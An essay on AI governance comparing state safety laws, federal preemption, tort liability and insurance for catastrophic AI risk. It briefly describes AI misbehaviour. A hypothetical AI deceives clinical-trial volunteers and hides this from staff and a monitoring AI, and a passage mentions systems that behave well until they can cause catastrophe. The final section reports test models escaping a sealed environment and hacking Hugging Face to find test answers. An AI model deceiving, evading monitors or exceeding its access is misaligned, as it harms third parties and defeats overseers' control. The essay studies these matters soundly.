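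Suppose, for illustration, that having no law is worth 0, the state law 40 and a good federal law 100. If the federal law has a 30% chance of passing, holding out for it is worth 30, so the state law is better. The state law looks better still if passing it doesn't change the chance of a federal law, because the public could get the state law now and perhaps the federal one later. A critic could argue that the federal law is more likely to pass than that, that a state law makes a good federal one harder to get, or that the state law does more harm than good, which would make it worth less than 0.

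### What the critics had actually argued

Frazier's *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025) gives Salib's charge some support. Frazier asks whether the act "fulfills the ideal aims of AI regulation", among them encouraging innovation, preventing harm, compensating victims and giving everyone predictable rules. He answers that it does not, but hardly any law would fulfil those aims. He devotes little more than a closing paragraph to the centralised federal approach he recommends instead, though he refers readers to an earlier piece he wrote with Thierer.

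Most of the article consists of practical objections to the bill. The table applies Williamson's rule that only costs that differ between the options count.

| Frazier's objection to RAISE | Would a similar federal law share the problem? |
|---|---|
| The fines are trivial for a giant company and could ruin a small one | Yes, unless Congress set them differently |
| A short-staffed attorney general may go after small labs first | Less so, because federal agencies have more money and expertise |
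| State judges know little about AI and may set bad precedents | Probably, since most federal judges are not AI specialists either |
| Nobody agrees on what "reasonable" protections are | Yes |
| There are too few qualified auditors | Yes, although they would have only one law to learn |
| Fifty states could impose conflicting duties | No |

Only the objections about enforcement and conflicting duties clearly favour a federal law. For enforcement, Frazier offers evidence from real institutions. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and an adviser to the European Parliament doubted that countries with budget crises would pay to enforce the EU's AI Act. This is the right kind of evidence for a comparison, but it covers only one side. The other objections could count against having any law at all. Frazier says that such legislation "risks doing more harm than good",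 but he estimates neither.

Others objected to the bill for reasons that have little to do with Congress. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, for instance, criticizes how much authority the bill gives the state's executive agencies.

It is harder to accuse Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) of the nirvana fallacy. Their paper, *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, discusses an early version of SB 1047, which would have created a new state regulator. The bill would also have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that their models could not cause $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, or a mass-casualty event involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They doubted that a state with a $60 billion budget deficit could hire people able to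 oversee this. They also asked what it means for a model to "cause" damage when an attacker might have used it only to write a deceptive email.

Their main objection was that California's law would govern AI for the whole country, because most large AI labs are in the state, even though most Americans have no vote there. This objection would stand even if the bill were perfectly drafted and California enforced it well.

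They also did not promise a federal safety law. They observed that the Senate's working group on AI had recommended spending $32 billion on research and had given little priority to regulating models, and they suggested that Congress may have chosen this deliberately. If so, their real alternative to SB 1047 was a national decision that might well be to do nothing for now, which was plainly an available option. Ball also helped draft a federal bill to override laws like SB 1047. One of his co-authors presents the bill in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

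A year before Salib argued that Congress could wait and override bad state laws later, they had already answered this point. They argued that AI companies decide on investments years in advance, so a bad law could push the industry onto the wrong path before Congress removed it, and that the United States could lose its lead if it were delayed by a few years.

Ball and Rozenshtein differ from Salib mostly over the size of the danger. They concede that laws like SB 1047 "are a good bet" for anyone who believes that there is a substantial near-term risk of catastrophe and that preventing it is worth the delay to useful systems, but they were more optimistic. Salib addresses people who share his belief in the risk, and for them his argument is strong. For a reader who thinks the risk is small or distant, the state law may be worse than no law, and reaching that view doesn't require imagining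 a perfect Congress.

### What became of the bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later California adopted a milder bill, SB 53, which was the first American law on the most advanced AI models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe its approach as "trust but verify". Developers must publish how they test their models, reduce risks and protect against theft, and they must follow what they have published. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The strictest duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 calculations.

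New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that much of the final text copies the Californian law word for word. The bar on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk disappeared, along with the higher fines and the wider reporting duties. In the memo she issued on signing, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. (A law firm's summary, Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, gives 1 July 2027.)

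New York got a state law, as Salib had said it could, but it was weaker than he expected. Hochul negotiated away parts of the bill, including the duty to take reasonable care, which Salib had defended and Frazier had called too vague. People who judge a bill by the text the legislature passes are also judging a slightly idealized version, because the governor may still negotiate changes to it.

Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Chris MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for an advocacy group that opposed the ban. House leaders then tried to attach preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill but gave up, according to MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*.

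These failures are awkward for both sides. Frazier had written that the federal approach was gaining momentum in Congress. Salib had assumed that preemption would be available whenever it was needed, but a Congress that can't agree on a safety law may also fail to override the states in time. Salib could fairly answer that senators had little reason to override state safety laws in 2025, since no state had done anything alarming yet.

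His forecast about copying held up well. Besides New York, Illinois passed a law with transparency rules almost identical to California's, and legislators in Michigan and Utah introduced similar bills. Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in February 2026 that the feared patchwork had not appeared, at least for frontier models. But state AI laws on other subjects vary a good deal. Texas, for example, forbids building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, while Colorado has rules on automated decisions that affect consumers.

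The critics were closer to right about the states' capacity. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) favours regulation but still finds the state laws weak. He reports that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Frazier had predicted a different but related problem, that companies would write ever longer reports for show. The Illinois law requires outside audits, but each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, and he doubts that Illinois has the staff to prevent it. Phillips-Robins and Singer add that neither California's law nor New York's explains how officials should analyse the reports they receive.

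In 2026, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have copied much of SB 53, added licensed auditors, and given a federal AI centre $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years.

Bullock's response shows that advocates can level the charge at each other. When a group of House Democrats complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", he asked which bill did. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but opposed it as written because it would have overridden too many other state laws and blocked stronger ones that states might pass before 2030. He wanted the sponsors to narrow the preemption.

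Within weeks they introduced a bill that seems to go some way towards this. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would set a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk. Holding out for a better bill can therefore work when the sponsors are still revising and the critic says exactly what to change, which is different from opposing a finished bill in favour of one that nobody has written.

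But the better bill has not passed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before a House committee in September. That month, Akul Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the Republican-led Congress had declined to pass restrictions on AI. Democrats, who take control in January 2027, plan bills on independent testing and liability for harm, but these are unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president.

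Salib's forecast about Congress has held for almost a year and a half since his article. If the ten-year ban had passed in 2025, the country would have had neither the three state laws nor a federal one. It is harder to say how much the state laws affect the danger, especially since New York's has not yet taken effect.

But Salib was wrong to expect no federal action, and his opponents did not foresee what happened either. In June 2026, after Anthropic's newest models had shown a striking ability to break into computer systems, the White House set up a voluntary programme to test such models before release. On 12 June the government also used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes this as de facto licensing, improvised under laws that Congress wrote for other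 purposes and with no due process for the company. In 2025 both sides had assumed that the alternative to a state law was either a federal law or no regulation. Neither had compared the RAISE Act with sudden executive action taken without a statute designed for the job.

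## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

When Abbott opposed new AI regulation, he pointed to existing laws. The most general is tort law, which lets people sue whoever injures them or damages their property. It appeals to people who distrust regulators because no official has to foresee the danger or write a rule against it. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will prevent that harm whenever prevention costs less, and it can use everything it knows about its own product. This incentive works only if the company can pay for the harm.

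### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such a company will behave. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave him owing $100,000 like one that would leave him owing $30,000, because either would take all he has. He therefore has too little reason to be careful or to give up the dangerous activity.

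Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss if the accident happens. Society does best with the x that minimises

x + p(x)L,

which is the cost of care plus the expected loss. A firm with assets A that has to pay for any harm it causes minimises

x + p(x)min(L, A),

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, sets out the model in this form, with different letters. If the firm's assets cover the loss, the two expressions are identical and the firm takes the right amount of care. If they don't, it stops too soon. Society wants spending to continue until one more dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected loss, but the firm stops once one more dollar saves it only a dollar of expected damages. The poorer the firm, the earlier it stops.

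In an example with invented figures, an AI system might cause $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $50 billion. A $1 billion precaution would cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, to society, but only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $0.25 billion, to the developer. The developer therefore skips it, and society loses a net $4 billion. The developer would need more than $200 billion in assets for the precaution to more than pay for itself.

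The same gap distorts the decision whether to release the system. Suppose the release would earn the developer $3 billion and benefit nobody else. Even with the precaution, the release would cost society $6 billion ($1 billion for the precaution and $5 billion of expected harm), so the developer should not release the system. But the developer can skip the precaution and expect a profit of $2.5 billion after paying $0.5 billion in damages.

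A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* thought the prospect of bankruptcy would deter a company like Facebook well enough, even if its assets didn't cover the loss. Bankruptcy does deter, and managers who fear losing their company may take more care than the formula predicts. But the developer in the example faces only a 1% chance of losing $50 billion, so it would pay no more than $0.25 billion to halve that chance.

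Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that studies of environmental hazards have found strong evidence of the effect outside the model.

### Firms that take too much care

Shavell assumed that taking care requires effort but no money. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered care that costs money and found that a firm near bankruptcy may take either too little care or too much.

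Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, point out that if an accident would take everything a firm has left, victims cannot collect what the firm has already spent on safety. The firm therefore minimises x + p(x)(A − x), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and A is its initial assets. One more dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars in expectation.

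For example, a small firm with $10 million might do $12 million of harm. A $2 million precaution would cut the chance of that harm from 60% to 45%. This would prevent $1.8 million of expected harm, so the precaution isn't worth the price. But without it, the firm expects to lose 60% of $10 million, or $6 million. With it, the firm spends $2 million and expects to lose 45% of the remaining $8 million, for a total of $5.6 million. The firm therefore buys the precaution, and its potential victims in effect bear part of the cost.

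This matters little for rare catastrophes. At a risk of 0.5%, the discount on the $1 billion precaution is only $5 million. Shavell noted in 2005 that the effect weakens as the probability of harm falls, and Trout draws the same conclusion about catastrophic risks.

### What richer companies change

The leading AI developers are now large firms. According to Trout, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and a market value in the low trillions. Any of them could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover. AI companies have become more valuable since then. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a report that the big US technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year.

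How much this helps depends on the size of the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The table shows what share of each harm a firm would have to take into account at three hypothetical levels of wealth.

| Harm | Firm with $50 billion | Firm with $500 billion | Firm with $3 trillion |
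|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $125 billion (Katrina) | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| $16 trillion (the pandemic) | 0.3% | 3% | 19% |

A firm's growth from $50 billion to $500 billion makes a great difference for harms between roughly those amounts. It also helps with the $1 trillion harm, because the precaution is now worth $2.5 billion to the firm. The firm will pay $1 billion for it but would still refuse to pay $3 billion. For a harm on the scale of the pandemic, even the richest firm in the table ignores four-fifths of the damage.

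A high share price also overstates what victims could collect. Much of an AI company's value comes from profits that investors expect in the future, and a disaster could wipe those out. The owners would still lose that value, so the risk of losing it may make them careful. New equipment doesn't help victims much if the company borrowed against it, since secured lenders get paid first. If investors value a company highly because the first firm to build a very powerful system stands to make a fortune, the company also has more to gain from skipping a slow precaution.

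A single enormous harm can bankrupt a rich company. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused such a harm and is waiting for the court's judgment. It expects to lose everything, so it has little to fear from a second disaster, and a risky new product might earn enough to save it. He calls releasing a product in this position "gambling for resurrection."

### Strict liability and negligence

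The incentives also depend on which rule the courts apply. Under negligence, whoever causes a harm pays for it only if they failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay regardless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples of strict liability: blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Shavell found that a firm with few assets has a stronger incentive to take care under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, while under strict liability, taking care only makes a payment less likely. If courts treat the precaution in the earlier example as reasonable care, taking it saves the $50 billion developer all $0.5 billion of its expected damages under negligence, compared with $0.25 billion under strict liability. The developer would then buy a precaution that costs $0.4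 billion, but still not one that costs $1 billion.

Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule for AI partly for this reason. In one of his illustrations, a developer with $5 billion might cause a $200 billion harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The table's two right-hand columns are calculated from his figures. One adds each programme's cost to the expected damages, and the other adds it to the expected harm.

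| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the firm under strict liability | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the firm chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that a negligence rule would give it a significant incentive to adopt the other two. He is right about the advanced programme if courts accept it as reasonable care, because the firm would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it expects the basic programme to cost. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, the firm would have to spend $200 million to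 escape liability. It would do better to run the basic programme and risk losing everything, so for a firm this small the stricter standard produces less safety than the laxer one.

Weil sees a different gap in negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, who cites a 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that courts can only ask whether a developer took reasonable precautions, so they cannot blame it for releasing a system whose dangerous behaviour nobody knew how to prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can find it careless to do something at all. He quotes Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's highest court, who said in a 1951 case that if playing cricket on a certain ground creates a substantial risk, nobody should play it there. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers who had defended themselves by saying that their model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, but found only developers who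 said they had taken reasonable precautions.

### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil accepts that no court can collect damages for the worst disasters. He proposes that courts charge for the risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for. Developers would be strictly liable and would owe punitive damages (a sum on top of compensation) whenever the accident could easily have been a catastrophe.

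In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the staff and a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant another $20 million.

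The $2 billion award matches the expected harm only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a deployment that imposes $2 billion of expected harm. To close the gap, the court would have to award $20 billion. If only one deployment in a hundred led to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $200 billion, which many developers could not pay, so the original problem would return.

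In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges that his mechanism would not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce a warning. A system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm would cause no near misses for which courts could award damages.

Another commenter on the same LessWrong post raises a similar worry, asking whether tort law would discourage only the "small" incidents. The developer in Weil's example could train its system never to deceive trial volunteers, while leaving it just as ready to deceive people when more is at stake. The lawsuits and the warnings would stop, but a catastrophe would be no less likely. Weil grants that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do little about large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Nobody can settle the question in general, because the answer depends on whether a given fix changes the system's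 behavior everywhere or only in the situations that lead to lawsuits.

Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove. Due process concerns also make courts reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation, and the multiple in his example is 200. He notes that some precedents support large multiples. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

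Finally, a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, and with less evidence, because the jury will have seen how the system failed. This is a good comparative argument because it applies the same test to both institutions. But regulators can often use a rougher estimate. To decide whether to require a $1 billion precaution that halves the risk of a $1 trillion harm, they need to know only whether the risk is above 0.2%. A jury needs the number itself, because any error changes the award by the same proportion.

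### Friedman's shared liability

Friedman proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe that costs more than it can pay, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest, each in proportion to how risky it is. He takes the idea from the state guaranty associations that pay claims when an American insurer becomes insolvent. He hopes that developers would then watch one another, share safety tools and agree on standards.

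Suppose five developers have $50 billion each, and one of them is considering the $1 billion precaution. It would lose its $50 billion in a disaster with or without the plan, so the precaution is still worth only $0.25 billion to it. But under the plan, the other four would also lose $50 billion each, so the precaution is worth $0.25 billion to each of them too. Together the five value it at $1.25 billion, which is more than it costs, and they could split the cost at $0.2 billion each.

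The plan therefore works only if the developers can make and enforce such a bargain. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed in September 2026 gives companies another reason to want the exemption.

Another objection is moral hazard, since a firm may be less careful if its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has exhausted its own resources, which preserves its existing incentive to be careful, as the example shows. But he also considers exceptions to this rule, such as one for a firm on the verge of a major safety breakthrough. A developer that expected to qualify would have less reason to be careful than it has now.

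It may also be hard to assign the shares. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) and revenue from AI products. These mostly measure size, so a large developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before. Friedman warns that a regulation tied to a fixed number of parameters could soon miss dangerous models, because new designs might become dangerous at smaller sizes. His formula has the same weakness, and some official would have to keep it up to date.

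Even under a perfect formula, the industry cannot pay more than it has. The five developers could pay a quarter of a $1 trillion loss and less than 2% of a $16 trillion one, and a catastrophe that turned the public against AI would probably reduce the wealth of all five at once. Friedman also concedes that the plan has no effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

### Whether courts or regulators should lead

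Weil's 2024 article responds to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued that tort law should fill gaps until regulation arrives and support it afterwards. Besides the limit on what a company can pay, they pointed out that victims may struggle to prove which AI system harmed them, and that a claim can take years or decades to reach judgment. They also worried about a winner's curse. If developers decide for themselves how much to fear a lawsuit, the company that most underestimates its own risk will make the boldest releases.

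Weil answered that regulators know less about the technology than the companies do, so some regulations will be too strict and others too lax. A regulator can make developers adopt known safety practices but has trouble making them discover new ones. Developers who expect to pay for every harm have a reason to keep looking for new safety practices.

Ramakrishnan has since raised a problem for that last claim. A developer that investigates a danger creates documents that plaintiffs can use against it, so liability can also discourage developers from investigating. It can even favour publishing a model for anyone to download over running it as an online service, although publishing is riskier. The service's logs may help victims prove that a criminal used the model, whereas victims may never find out that a criminal used a downloaded copy. He thinks a negligence rule partly offsets this, because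 a jury may punish a reckless release, but he doubts that any liability rule can remove the problem.

Shavell's model implies that regulation has an advantage, because a regulator can impose a penalty before anybody is hurt, when the penalty can be small enough for the firm to pay. In the example, the $50 billion developer saves $0.75 billion by skipping the precaution, so a $1 billion fine would persuade it to take the precaution if it were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion. This works only if the regulator knows about the precaution, can tell whether the developer has taken it, and has the legal power to impose such a fine. The New York bill that Salib defended set fines of $10 million to $30 million. Shavell warned that safety regulation is limited by the authority's ability to devise it. He added that it doesn't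 stop firms from doing too much of a dangerous activity, because a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

Both sides partly idealise the institution they prefer. Van der Merwe and colleagues admit that regulators can fall behind the technology and come under the influence of the companies they oversee, but they use these faults mainly as reasons to keep tort law alongside regulation. When they find that tort law cannot deter the largest harms, they take the step Demsetz objected to in Arrow, calling regulation "an obvious way to address this problem" without asking how well a real agency would address it.

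Ramakrishnan's 2026 article has a similar gap. He wants government institutions or "credibly neutral" experts to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks. But he also says that injured people may have trouble finding expert witnesses because many independent specialists used to work for the developers, probably still hold shares in them, and depend on them for access to their systems. A law could guarantee access, but the specialists would still have their shares and friendships, which would be as much of a problem for a regulator as for a plaintiff.

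Weil compares regulators as they are with courts that do not exist yet. These courts would apply strict liability to AI, award punitive damages without proof of malice, and estimate remote risks well enough to set the amount. He wants legislatures to make these changes because judges would take too long. His plan therefore depends on the same legislatures that have produced so little AI regulation, and their record counts against his liability plan as well as against direct regulation. He acknowledges the cases where liability fails, including foreign developers with no assets in the country, and accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary.

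Some critics reject liability as well. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) replies to an article in which Frazier supported a federal moratorium. Frazier argued that state liability rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers, and that it was too early to rely on existing tort law. A critic can reasonably prefer lawsuits to licences, but one who opposes both has to explain what else would make a developer take into account the harm it might do to strangers.

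### Limited liability as a rule of law

A libertarian could object that this argument blames the market for something the state has done. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but do not have to pay its debts out of their other wealth. This is a rule of corporate law, and legislatures make it easy to use. Shavell noted in 1986 that Delaware required no minimum capital to form a company.

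Lenders and suppliers can protect themselves against limited liability. A bank that knows the shareholders won't pay the company's debts can charge more interest or ask for a personal guarantee. Accident victims never negotiated with the company, but the law limits their claims too, so limited liability subsidizes risk at their expense.

Limited liability causes only part of this failure. The developer with $50 billion and a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm creates an expected harm of $10 billion. It expects to pay $0.5 billion of that, which leaves $9.5 billion for other people to bear. If courts could also take $450 billion from its shareholders, expected damages would rise to $5 billion. The shareholders would then want the company to take the $1 billion precaution, since it would save them and the company $2.5 billion in expected damages. On these invented figures, limited liability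 accounts for $4.5 billion of the gap. The other $5 billion would remain under any legal rule, because the company and its owners together don't have $1 trillion.

The libertarian point is partly right. It also weakens the case for the present arrangement, because anyone who defends that arrangement as the free market is defending a legal privilege. But unlimited shareholder liability needs scrutiny too. Shavell thought that extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the extent that they have assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A parent company that owns an AI laboratory meets both conditions, while a retired teacher whose pension fund holds a few of its shares meets neither. If every shareholder were liable without limit, courts would have to pursue millions of people, and the shares might end up with owners who have little to lose or who live where the courts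 cannot reach them.

A legislature could instead demand a minimum level of assets as the price of limited liability. Shavell's objection is that this shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average. He imagines a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only $100,000. A rule that its owner must have $2 million would exclude some who could easily afford the $100,000. In AI, a requirement large enough for a $1 trillion harm would leave the technology to a handful of giant companies. (Compulsory insurance would avoid some of this, if anybody would sell it.)

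Ramakrishnan suggests that if a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe and had not hired credible outside investigators to look for that kind of danger, its directors and senior officers should have to pay damages personally. Their wealth would cover very little of a $1 trillion loss. But a chief executive about to skip a precaution would risk losing personal wealth, and could protect it by letting outsiders investigate the risks that liability otherwise gives a company reason to ignore.

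## Risks that insurers will not cover

A company that could not pay for a disaster might buy insurance against it. The insurer would lose money if the company were careless, so it would have a reason to inspect the company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. Advocates reply that catastrophic AI risk is uninsurable, meaning that private insurers either will not cover it at a price developers would pay or could not pay the claims.

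Arrow and Demsetz also disagreed about missing insurance, and Demsetz thought that the lack of a policy did not prove that the market had failed.

### Whether Demsetz's answer works here

Demsetz replied to Arrow that moral hazard is one more cost of providing insurance. Where that cost is too high, he wrote in a passage quoted by the Fraser Institute, it may be that "self-insurance is economic", meaning that people may do better to bear the risk themselves.

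The same chapter applies his reasoning to a textbook by Harvey Rosen and Ted Gayer. No company sells insurance against becoming poor, because policyholders might stop working hard and the insurer could not easily tell idleness from bad luck. Rosen and Gayer count this as a market failure. But if monitoring policyholders would cost more than the insurance is worth to them, selling it would benefit nobody.

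People who go without poverty insurance bear the loss themselves if they become poor, so they have good reason to weigh it properly. When an AI developer goes without insurance, much of the potential loss falls on strangers. The developer in the last section has $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Full cover would cost it at least $10 billion, the expected claim, but without cover it expects to lose only $0.5 billion. It would therefore refuse the policy even if the insurer sold it at cost and there were no moral hazard. The lack of a policy shows only that cover costs more than it is worth to the developer, and cover could still be worth its cost to society as a whole.

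Demsetz's answer limits the advocates' claim but does not refute it. A developer that can pay for the harm it causes is insuring itself. If the same company does $20 billion of damage, it bears the whole loss, so the lack of a policy is not a failure. A law that forces a developer to buy cover also does not remove moral hazard. If the insurer cannot see what the developer is doing, the developer may take less care than before, because it has less of its own money at stake.

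The strangers can insure their own lives and homes, which would compensate some of them but give the developer no reason to be careful. Their insurers could sue the developer afterwards, but could collect no more than the developer has.

A lack of insurance removes one possible remedy for a developer's inability to pay damages. Advocates often present it as a separate failure, but counting both in full counts part of the problem twice.

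### What makes a risk insurable

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each, and each house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The insurer can expect about ten fires and $3 million in claims a year, and will seldom see more than 20 fires. If it charges each owner somewhat more than $300, it can nearly always pay. Now suppose instead that the houses share a wiring fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of burning them all down. The average yearly loss is still $3 million, but if the fault causes a fire, the insurer will owe $3 billion at once.

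Thousands of businesses rely on the same few AI models, so a single fault could cause losses at many of them at once. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point. It uses nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst and the average loss would be, how often losses happen, and whether customers know much more about the risk than the insurer does. The other four concern premiums, limits on cover, public policy and the law.

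The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. It found that the technology failed three, had serious difficulty with five and passed one. Two of the failures concerned the size of the worst loss and the fact that customers know more than insurers. Allen names the third as the frequency of losses in his summary, but as the average loss in his detailed discussion. He illustrates the problem with average losses by comparing the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

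These verdicts are about ordinary business losses. A catastrophe raises three further difficulties, which need different remedies.

One reason insurers will not cover some risks is the lack of data. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100, there is an 82% chance of seeing none in 20 years. If it is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none is 98%. Twenty years without a disaster therefore do little to show which risk an insurer faces, although the right premium for the first is ten times that for the second. Insurers can work without claims data by studying how a system might fail, as nuclear insurers do, and they can charge extra for their uncertainty. Better reporting would also help. Allen wants a shared database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which American pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year. But a thousand reports of chatbots inventing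 medical codes would do little to help insurers estimate the chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic.

Some losses are also too large to insure, however good the data. Even if everyone agreed that a developer had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which would make $1 billion a fair premium, no insurer could honestly sell the policy, because none could pay the claim. A government could pay more, because it can tax and can borrow more than any company. This advantage of the state doesn't depend on officials understanding AI better than anyone else.

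The last of these risks is extinction, which would leave nobody to claim or to pay. An insurer could sell cover against it for almost nothing and never pay a claim, so a law requiring such cover would not improve safety. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments could not pay either. A charge for this risk can influence the developer only if the developer has to pay it beforehand.

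### The market in 2026

Insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks far smaller than these. A standard exclusion for generative AI, written by a company that supplies policy wording to many American insurers, took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI that year and state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of such requests. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover merely because the person suing it alleged that AI was used. Other filings are precautionary. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

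Allen's paper reproduces a table of 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of business policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. That figure makes the gap in coverage look worse than it is, because a business doesn't need all eight policies to cover the same loss. If exactly one type of policy covered each kind of loss, 98 combinations would still be excluded. Injury and property damage caused by faulty AI remained insurable under ordinary liability policies.

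The shortage of cover is clearer for AI developers. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while the new specialist AI insurers offer at most $50 million per customer. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, said insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

An accident in July 2026 showed how a third party can be left with a loss. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The models got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. They touched no customer data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that might have settled who would pay, and OpenAI had not agreed to its request for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences.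 Security chiefs who studied the incident advised companies to check how their policies define a "user", since a definition limited to employees and contractors might exclude an AI agent.

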